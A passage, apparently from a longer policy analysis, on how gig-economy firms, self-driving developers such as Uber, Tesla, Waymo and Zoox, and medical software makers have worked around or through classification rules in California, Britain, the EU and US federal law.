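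Proposition 22 replaced the ABC test for app-based drivers with conditions that the companies already met. A driver is a contractor if the company does not fix their hours, does not require them to accept any particular request, and lets them work for competitors and in other jobs. Whether driving is part of Uber's usual business no longer matters. In return, drivers got some benefits, including accident insurance, a health-insurance payment for those who drive enough hours, and guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile.

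The guarantee covers only "engaged" time, from accepting a request to completing it. In 2021 the minimum wage at large companies was $14, so the guarantee was $16.80 an hour. Suppose a driver spends a third of the time waiting:

$16.80 × 2/3 = $11.20 per hour on the app

That is $2.80 below the minimum wage, before subtracting the cost of running the car. The mileage payment was about half of the 56 cents a mile that the IRS then allowed for business driving.

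Surveys of actual pay are consistent with this. In 2022 the research group PolicyLink, working with a drivers' organisation, estimated the median driver's pay at $6.20 an hour after subtracting expenses and the value of lost benefits. The sample was small, and the drivers' organisation, which opposed the measure, helped collect the data. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who had more data, also found net earnings well below the minimum wage. The companies' figures are much higher, mainly because they tend to leave out waiting time and car expenses.

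The case for Proposition 22 is that drivers value flexibility more than these numbers suggest. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, some of whom had worked for Uber, estimated in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019) that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from less flexible ones. Critics call the choice between flexibility and employment a false one, because employment law does not require fixed shifts. But employment can still reduce flexibility in practice, since a company that must pay for waiting time has a reason to limit who can wait. When New York City set a pay standard in 2019 that took idle time into account, Uber and Lyft began to lock drivers out of their apps at quiet times, even though those drivers were still contractors.

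The change also hurt customers and other workers. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash added customer fees to cover the new benefits. Within months of the vote, the grocery company Albertsons, which owns Vons, replaced many of its own delivery drivers in California with DoorDash's contractors. In 2021 Uber withdrew a feature that let drivers set their own prices, which it had introduced while AB 5 threatened its use of contractors. The new law did not depend on whether drivers set prices, so the feature no longer served a legal purpose.

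Drivers and a union challenged the measure. A trial judge held it unconstitutional in 2021, an appeals court mostly reversed that decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. Before the Supreme Court, the challengers argued that voters could not take drivers out of the workers' compensation system because California's constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over it. The court held that voters share that power. It did not consider whether drivers are, in substance, employees.

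Proposition 22 is hard to undo because the legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority and only in keeping with its purpose. But the appeals court had struck out a clause that would have protected the measure from laws on collective bargaining, which allowed the legislature in 2025 to let ride-hailing drivers form unions while remaining contractors. The companies accepted this as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance that ride-hailing rules require them to carry for people, including passengers, injured by uninsured or underinsured motorists, from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident.

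### Uber v Aslam

In February 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled on a claim by Yaseen Aslam and other Uber drivers that they were "workers", a category in British law between employee and self-employed. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays but not to protection from unfair dismissal. Uber's contracts described the company as a booking agent and each driver as a business selling rides to passengers.

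The court started from the facts of the working relationship rather than the contracts. Parliament had passed these protections because employers can dictate terms to people with less power, so the protections would be useless if an employer could defeat them with its own wording. Uber set the fare and the contract terms, penalised drivers who refused too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage them, and kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other directly. A driver who wanted to earn more could do little except work longer. Similar facts decided the Élite Taxi case, though it concerned a licence rather than wages.

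Within a month of the ruling, Uber said it would treat its more than 70,000 British drivers as workers, with holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage. But it counted their working time only from when they accepted a trip, so they were still not paid for waiting. The court had upheld a finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, in their licensed area and ready to accept trips.

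The ruling did not automatically change the rest of the industry. Bolt, an Estonian competitor, did not introduce holiday pay until 2024, and later that year it lost its own case. Deliveroo won in the Supreme Court in 2023. Shortly before a hearing on whether its riders could unionise, it had given them a contractual right to send a substitute. The court held that riders really could use that right, and that people who can hand the job to someone else are not in an employment relationship. It applied the same approach as in Aslam, but Deliveroo had changed its working arrangements as well as the wording of its contracts.

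The minimum wage also did not determine how Uber divided fares with its drivers. University of Oxford researchers studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers and reported in 2025 that average hourly pay before costs had fallen from about £22 to £19 after Uber introduced variable pricing. The drivers had volunteered their data, and the study measured the pricing change, not the effect of worker status. Contract wording still affected how much tax was due. From January 2026, Uber's contracts outside London made drivers the sellers of their rides, which avoids value-added tax on most of the fare because few drivers earn enough to have to charge it.

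### The European presumption of employment

The European Commission wanted to spare workers lawsuits over their employment status. Its 2021 proposal listed signs of control, such as setting pay or restricting work for others. A platform that met at least two would have counted as an employer, according to epravo.cz's *EU*. Governments could not agree on the list. The final Platform Work Directive left the criteria largely to each member state, according to *EU Platform Work Directive* by the employment law firm Littler.

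Under the EU directive's legal presumption, national law must treat a person as an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also regulates management by algorithm. Workers can get information about automated systems and ask for a human review of important decisions, and only a person can suspend or dismiss them. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, who support the law, cite a Commission estimate that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status.

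Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. This count is slightly generous, because Lithuania's parliament voted 93 to 3, with 10 abstentions, on 1 December, and a headline in 15min's *Nuo sausio* dates the changes from January.

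The four laws set different tests for employment. In Italy, once a worker establishes certain elements listed in the decree, the platform has to prove that the worker is self-employed, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Piattaforme digitali, presunzione relativa di lavoro subordinato* (2026). An earlier Italian decree, from April, had already counted control by algorithm as a sign of employment. Lithuania's test relies on how the platform actually organises the work, according to a parliamentary release in ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. Slovakia changed its general definition of "dependent work", which no longer requires the employer to set the working hours (Paul Hastings, *Slovakia*, 2026). This matters for couriers, who usually choose when to log in. Slovak platforms must also report the number, pay and hours of their workers to the labour inspectorate,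 which would otherwise have to get this evidence from individual complaints.

Estonia chose the lightest version. Under the ministry's draft, a worker could go to a labour disputes committee and show, for example, that the platform sets the pay, assigns tasks or imposes sanctions. The platform would then have to prove that the worker was independent. But the draft relied on an existing law that presumes no employment where people freely choose the time, place and manner of their work. Bolt, which has no Estonian drivers on employment contracts, told ERR News that nothing would change for it. The ministry mostly agreed, according to ERR News' *Bolt*, which also mentions an earlier report that Bolt had drafted a version of the Estonian government's position against the directive.

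Elsewhere, delay has helped the platforms. The blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) explains that a worker can rely on a directive not yet transposed into national law against the state, but not against a private company. A courier in Paris therefore cannot use the directive's new presumption of employment against a delivery app, and French law still presumes that registered platform workers are independent. The CJEU can eventually fine France, but the Commission has taken about a year and a half on average to handle such cases before they reach the court.

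It is too early to measure how the directive has affected pay or employment. Spain offers the closest precedent, because it introduced a presumption of employment for delivery riders in 2021. Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo kept using freelancers, and announced only in December 2024 that it would employ its riders. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in unpaid contributions and fines. The presumption eventually changed the business, but Glovo had more than three years to compete against companies that had already hired their riders.

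### Which answers lasted

When courts classify workers by how the work is actually done, companies respond by changing how it is done. *Курьеры и таксисты платформ* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports on a legal analysis for Estonia's parliamentary foresight centre, which found that most European court disputes ended with employee status, after which the platforms reorganised the work. Sometimes that is what the law intended, since a driver who can really set prices and refuse trips needs less protection. Subcontracting is a less welcome response. In German food delivery, a rider's employer may be a small intermediary rather than the platform. The upper house of Germany's parliament has asked for a rule that platforms employ riders directly, which *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports.

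The strength of a presumption of employment depends on what the company must prove to rebut it. Under the ABC test, it must prove three things. A Czech draft also puts the burden on the platform, but the platform need only show that one characteristic of employment is missing, according to DLA Piper's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. The draft also makes this easier to show, because it would recognise a worker as subordinate only if the employer does all four of the following: organises the work, supervises it, gives instructions and has the person work during working hours, according to epravo.cz's *Nový návrh zákona o platformové práci*. A courier who logs in at will might fall outside this definition on the last condition alone, whereas Slovakia has dropped set hours from its definition.

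A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has an even chance of winning on any one point, and that the points are independent:

| Rule | What the company must prove | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| ABC test | All three points | 0.5³ = 12.5% |
| Czech-style rule | Any one of four points | 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75% |

In practice the points overlap, so the actual gap would be smaller. But both rules are presumptions that the company has the burden of rebutting, and anyone who drafts such a presumption for AI products will face the same choice.

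The ballot measure gave the companies their most secure result because it changed the trigger and made the change difficult to amend. It is also hard to repeat, because few places let a company put a law directly to the voters. Massachusetts does, but its highest court removed a similar measure from the 2022 ballot. That measure combined drivers' status with a provision that might have limited the companies' liability to people injured by their drivers, and the court held that these were separate subjects. Two years later Uber and Lyft settled with the state, agreeing to pay $175 million and guarantee drivers $32.50 for each engaged hour. The settlement let the companies continue to treat drivers as contractors.

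## Self-driving firms and the definition of an autonomous vehicle, 2016 to 2026

California requires special permits for a car that drives itself but not for one that helps a human driver, so a developer can avoid the permits if the law treats its software as driver assistance. Uber argued in 2016 that its software was driver assistance, and lost. Tesla has since made the same argument about its own software and has largely won, although California found that Tesla misled customers about what the software could do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon's Zoox applied for permits instead.

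### Six levels and one legal line

Many self-driving rules use terms from SAE International, an engineering standards body that divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a system can warn the driver or brake in an emergency. Level 1 software controls either steering or speed. Level 2 software controls both, but a human is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upwards, the software does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 car can signal a person to take over. A Level 4 car can stop safely without help but works only under set conditions, such as within one city. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

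The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most in law. Under the SAE standard, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, not how well the car drives, and no test can measure the level. A car may complete a whole trip without help and still be Level 2 because its maker expects someone to supervise it. Intended use decides whether software is a medical device in much the same way.

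California's self-driving law, passed in 2012, draws its line in a similar place. It excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". A company whose cars do not qualify for this exclusion must first apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). If it wants to carry passengers, it also needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, as Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*, explains. That is the category into which the commission put Uber's business in 2013. The main differences for a ride service in 2026 are these:

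| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | No self-driving permit | Testing or deployment permit |
| CPUC permit | Ordinary charter or ride-hailing permit | Charter permit plus approval under a self-driving programme |
| Self-driving trip reports to the CPUC | None | Miles, locations and stoppages |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes involving a death, hospital treatment, an airbag or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian | The same crashes and many lesser ones |

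Federal vehicle standards apply at every level of automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets them for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The standards do not include a driving test for software. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car can meet them, but one without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. NHTSA can also demand a recall of any vehicle or equipment with a safety defect, whatever its level of automation.

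### comma.ai and Uber's San Francisco test

In 2016, George Hotz's startup comma.ai planned to sell a $999 device that would let some cars steer and control their own speed on motorways. In October, NHTSA sent the company questions about safety and warned of fines of up to $21,000 a day if it did not answer. comma.ai had said drivers must stay alert, but the agency expected some to rely on the device too much. Hotz cancelled the product the next day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, comma.ai released the software, openpilot, for anyone to use for free. It later sold hardware as a dashboard camera and development kit, and owners could load openpilot onto it themselves.

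This comes close to avoision. NHTSA regulates vehicles and equipment, and free code that a driver chooses to install is harder to fit into either category, though the car behaves the same way. openpilot may well have been safer than the agency feared. In 2020 Consumer Reports rated openpilot above the carmakers' systems it tested, partly because a camera checked that the driver was watching the road. But NHTSA had asked its questions before the launch, and because the device was cancelled, the agency never had to decide whether it was safe enough to sell.

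Uber was more confrontational. On 14 December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel. By then, twenty companies had obtained a DMV testing permit, which cost $150 and required them to report crashes and each time a human had to take over. Uber refused to apply. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, argued that the law covered only cars that could drive without anyone monitoring them, which Uber's could not yet do. He also pointed out that the DMV did not ask Tesla to get a permit for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

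The wording of the law gave Uber an argument, but Uber's reading would have made the testing permit pointless. The permit required a trained person in the driver's seat. If that person's presence meant the law did not apply to the car, nobody testing a car would have needed the permit.

One of Uber's cars ran a red light on the first day. Uber blamed the driver, but The New York Times later reported, citing internal documents, that the car had been driving itself. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no testing permit and where Governor Doug Ducey had publicly welcomed the company. Uber accepted a California permit after all in March 2017. California's 2018 regulations ruled out Uber's old argument by providing that a car's status as an autonomous test vehicle does not depend on whether an employee is there to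 monitor it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

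When the software finally detected the emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The design relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months earlier. The board also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

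Stricter oversight might not have saved Herzberg. California's permit required a trained driver and regular reports, but nobody at the DMV would have reviewed the braking delay, and Uber held that permit by the time of the crash. The reports might have given an earlier warning. Uber's Arizona figures became public only through a leak, when The New York Times reported after the crash that the company had struggled to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions there. Waymo's cars had averaged about 5,600 miles in California, where companies had to report the figure. Companies count interventions differently and test on different roads, but even a rough comparison should have worried a regulator.

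Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had argued in San Francisco that it needed no permit because a person was behind the wheel, and in Tempe the same arrangement left an employee with the criminal liability. Doctors face a similar risk when medical software escapes regulation because they review its output.

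### Tesla's Level 2 classification

Tesla began selling a package called Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016, and in 2020 it gave some customers software that could drive on city streets. Later that year, its lawyers told the DMV that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving was autonomous and that they expected the finished city-streets feature to remain at Level 2. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, the chief executive, was telling investors that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves more reliably than people.

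William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argued in 2022 that the lawyers' classification was wrong. They reasoned that if the level depends on what the maker is designing, then software meant to eventually drive alone is an unfinished Level 4 system, and the customer supervising it is an untrained test driver. The DMV said the same year that it was reconsidering its position, but it did not later require a permit.

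Tesla has the better reading of the statute, which defines an autonomous vehicle by what its system can do, not by what its maker hopes it will become. Every Tesla driver has also had to supervise the system, and the company has consistently told regulators so. In a filing to the CPUC, Tesla (2025) quoted the exclusion for driver assistance and described its software, now named Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as Level 2. Widen and Koopman are more persuasive about safety. Immature software poses much the same danger to pedestrians whether the person supervising it is a company employee or the car's buyer, and the employee at least gets training.

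### California's case over the names

California challenged Tesla's advertising instead. The DMV started investigating in May 2021 and filed its first complaint in July 2022. It objected mainly to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", but also to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that the advertising suggested the cars could drive themselves when they could not. In arguing this, the DMV was assuming that Tesla's classification was correct, so winning the case would not bring Tesla into the permit system.

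According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also claimed that California's advertising rules violated the First Amendment by restricting truthful speech. If a regulator's inaction counts as approval, a company that launches first strengthens its position with every year that passes without enforcement, even if the regulator merely lacked the staff or evidence to act.

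An administrative judge rejected Tesla's defence in November 2025. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before any suspension of sales.

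Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. The case ended almost five years after the investigation began, without interrupting Tesla's sales.

Tesla sued the DMV in the same month to overturn the finding, arguing that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla also claims in its complaint that the DMV never proved the names had misled consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

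Some research supports the DMV on that point. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, people saw only the names of several driver-assistance systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Names are only part of the problem, though. In the institute's 2022 survey of owners, users of General Motors' Super Cruise were even more likely than Autopilot users to say they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

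NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot from crash reports, describing a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In 2024 it closed a long investigation that had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. Unlike California's case, which led to a change of name, federal defect law led Tesla to change the product itself. That law applies regardless of a system's SAE level.

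Private lawsuits have had mixed results. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. In California, buyers who say they paid extra for software that does not work won the right to sue as a group, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the disputed statement. They did not decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the plaintiffs have asked the full court to reconsider. If the ruling stands, suing individually may cost many buyers more than they paid for the software.

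### Tesla's ride services in three states

Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with a paid driver at the wheel. It operates under the charter-party permit Tesla obtained in March 2025, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that a CPUC official compared the service to an Uber ride in which the driver happens to use Tesla's software, and confirmed that the reporting rules for self-driving services do not apply to it.

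Tesla's use of the charter permit is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, and the regulator agrees that the service qualifies for the permit. Tesla has also lobbied to keep the permit's terms as they are. When the CPUC reviewed its self-driving rules, Waymo proposed that Level 2 ride services should not call themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi", and should get each rider's consent. Tesla (2026) opposed both proposals, arguing that state law already prohibits false advertising and that the driver should decide when to use the software. It supported training for drivers and advance notice to passengers. Uber, which had blurred the distinction between driver assistance and automated driving in 2016, asked the commission to define it clearly.

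Tesla describes its service in Austin, Texas, differently. In the February 2026 filing, the company says it has run "an autonomous rideshare service" there since June 2025, although some press reports said the filing put the Austin cars at Level 2. The service began with an employee monitoring from the passenger seat, and in January 2026 Tesla started removing these monitors from some cars. Texas had made this easy in 2017, when it barred its cities from regulating ride-hailing or self-driving cars and set up no state permit for self-driving cars. A 2025 law added a state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, which relies mostly on the company's own statement that its cars meet the conditions.

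By June 2026 Tesla also offered rides in Dallas and Houston, and its executives said that the driverless Texas service had caused no accidents or injuries, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). For the Austin service as a whole, Tesla's reports to NHTSA list 14 crashes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, most of them minor and nearly all with a monitor on board. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential, so outsiders could not judge who was at fault. In October 2026 the company also faced an inquiry into a claim that its robotaxis were speeding in school zones, according to Claims Journal.

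Tesla does apply for self-driving permits when they suit its business. In August 2026 Nevada approved its application to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous taxis in the county around Las Vegas during its first year. Waymo and Aviari got permission for 1,000 each. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), the companies must carry insurance, keep inspection records, report crashes and ask before changing where or how the cars operate. So Tesla's conduct in California looks more like a way to sell rides before its software qualifies for a permit than opposition to permits in general.

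That choice may slow Tesla down later. Since April 2026, California has required 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one. Tesla has long held a DMV permit for testing with a driver but reported no autonomous test miles under it from 2020 to 2024. Miles its customers drive at Level 2 do not count as test miles.

### Waymo, Cruise and the cost of a permit

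Waymo began as Google's self-driving project, which Barry and Pollman use as an example of regulatory entrepreneurship. Google lobbied for some of the first state laws that allowed self-driving cars on roads. Once California had a permit system, however, Waymo followed it, moving from tests with a driver to tests without one and then to paid service.

The permit process was slow and gave opponents a hearing. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo's request to serve the whole city commercially, citing driverless cars that had blocked traffic for anything from minutes to hours. In August 2023 the commission approved Waymo and its rival Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo's approval survived a legal challenge. In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to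 scale up robotaxi service across California*). San Francisco could object to the service but had no power to block it, so a permit system did not give the people most affected control over the experiment either.

The DMV could act against Cruise within weeks of a crash because the company needed its continuing approval. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. In Tesla's case, the DMV had to prove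 that the advertising was unlawful, and the remedy was new advertising.

### Zoox and the federal exemption

Zoox builds a vehicle with two rows of seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Many federal standards are written for vehicles with a driver. Zoox announced that it had certified its own vehicle as compliant, instead of asking NHTSA for an exemption. It argued, in effect, that standards for human controls did not apply to a vehicle that had none.

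In March 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox's certification that its vehicles met federal safety standards. In August 2025 it closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles, on condition that the company remove or cover any statement that they met the standards. Like Uber, Zoox first interpreted the rules in its own favour, but it dropped that interpretation and applied for permission without first building a paid business on it.

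In July 2026 Zoox won the first exemption for paid robotaxis without human controls (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026). It covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, the legal maximum (Roy, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, 2026). NHTSA found the vehicle at least as safe as one that met the waived standards. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, cannot sell the vehicles to the public, and may face new conditions if they drive badly. It still needs state and local approval before it charges for rides (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

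California has faced a smaller version of the same problem. Its charter rules require the 19-point inspection that it also applied to ride-hailing cars in 2013, but Zoox's vehicle has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer to inspect. The CPUC gave Zoox exemptions, and Baker's proposed decision of September 2026 would make them unnecessary for equipment that state and federal law do not require. Neither the exemptions nor the proposal removes a safety duty, because a vehicle built without a speedometer poses no risk from a broken one.

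Federal officials are also rewriting the equipment rules, and in June 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. The government is also developing requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These requirements would fill the largest gap in the federal standards, which specify equipment such as mirrors in detail but do not require the software to recognise pedestrians.

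Congress has moved more slowly. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit on exempt vehicles in stages from 2,500 to 100,000 a year for each manufacturer, but the Senate never passed a matching bill. A House bill of the same name, introduced in 2026, would set the limit at 90,000 and require developers to prepare a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. Both bills would also restrict states' power to regulate how self-driving cars perform. Companies would then have less reason to choose between California and Texas, but the public would depend on NHTSA for the work California's agencies do now.

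### Crash reports, trip data and Level 2 taxis

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The cars had sent remote staff more requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed than the staff could handle. Tesla told the CPUC that its own cars completed every ride that day. That is plausible, since each had a human driver, but Tesla's statement is the only public evidence for it. Waymo and Zoox must report to the CPUC where each trip took place, how far the cars drove and every long stoppage. Tesla gives the CPUC none of this information, according to EVXL.

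Permits did not always produce good data either. Until April 2026, California required crash and intervention reports only from companies testing cars, so a company could have to report less to the DMV once it moved to full commercial service. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV learned of stranded cars through social media and the news. The new rules, which the DMV summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require reports of crashes, system failures, stranded cars and miles driven. The DMV can now shrink a fleet or keep it off certain roads, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*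 (2026), but the notice carries no set penalty.

Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the year before June 2026, but it is hard to judge whether that is a lot without knowing how many miles their cars drove. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, and outsiders can use that figure to estimate how often they crash. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles in several cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but others can check its crash count against federal reports.

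Tesla's main safety figure is harder to check. Tesla told the CPUC that a driver using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is seven times less likely to have an accident. But drivers choose when and where to switch the software on and take over when it struggles, so the figure covers the driver and the software together and cannot show how safe the software would be alone. It also does not show how much of the difference comes from the roads, the cars or the drivers.

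Waymo has asked the CPUC to make Level 2 ride services file the same quarterly reports as self-driving services with a human at the wheel. Tesla objects that this would confuse two distinct technologies, give the commission too much data of little value and discourage companies from using software that saves lives. It adds that NHTSA already collects reports of serious crashes and that the CPUC can ask for more when needed. Waymo would also gain from burdening a competitor, but Tesla's objection is weak for a taxi fleet, because a company that charges for each trip already records where it began and ended. Reporting miles and crashes would let the public compare the services without anyone deciding that Tesla's cars are autonomous. Baker's proposed decision does not address the idea.

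## Medical software, wearables and the edge of device law, 2016 to 2026

A developer can often avoid Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medical software by leaving the final decision to a doctor, much as Tesla avoids California's self-driving permit requirements by keeping a driver in charge. It can also sell a product for fitness or general wellness instead of for diagnosing disease. Congress wrote both exclusions into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA relaxed its policy on both in January 2026. By then the fitness company WHOOP had spent about eight months selling a blood-pressure feature that the FDA considered illegal.

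### Evidence of intended use

American law defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software alone can meet this definition. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually needs 510(k) clearance before selling it, which means showing the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) report that most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route. They warn that small differences can add up over a long series of clearances until a new device is very different from the one the FDA first examined.

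Under the regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the FDA judges a product's intended use by the company's "objective intent". It can infer this intent from labels, advertising and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company sells it, so printing "not for medical use" on the box does not settle the question. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) lists other possible evidence, including internal documents, instructions to sales staff and claims the company never made in public. So if a company advertises a wrist sensor for joggers but tells its salespeople to pitch it to heart clinics, the FDA can treat the sensor as a device.

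A company's knowledge of how people use its product is weaker evidence of intended use. The FDA may consider it, but the agency cannot find that a legally marketed device has a new intended use solely because the maker knows that health professionals use it for that purpose. As written, this protection does not cover a product that the FDA has never reviewed and that consumers use on themselves, which may matter for general-purpose chatbots.

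### The doctor as safeguard

The Cures Act takes some software that advises doctors, known as clinical decision support, out of the device definition altogether. The software must meet all four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
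2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The human-review exemption in medicine is therefore narrower than the one for driver assistance. Software that analyzes a mammogram is a device even if a radiologist checks every finding, because it fails the first criterion. Software that takes the radiologist's written report and suggests follow-up options can qualify for the exemption. Software that advises patients does not qualify, because no professional reviews the advice before the patient acts on it. Congress also kept the highest-risk software under device law and let the health secretary return any other software to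 it if that software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

The fourth criterion relies on the doctor's judgment. A doctor who can see why the software recommends a drug can compare those reasons with what they know about the patient, and reject the advice if it doesn't fit. The software then works much like a textbook, and the doctor's training protects the patient. In one FDA example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies if it names the guideline it applies, shows how the patient's data match the guideline and reports any missing data. A program that ranks treatments for depression remains a device if it withholds the full studies behind the ranking and does not identify those that best match the patient.

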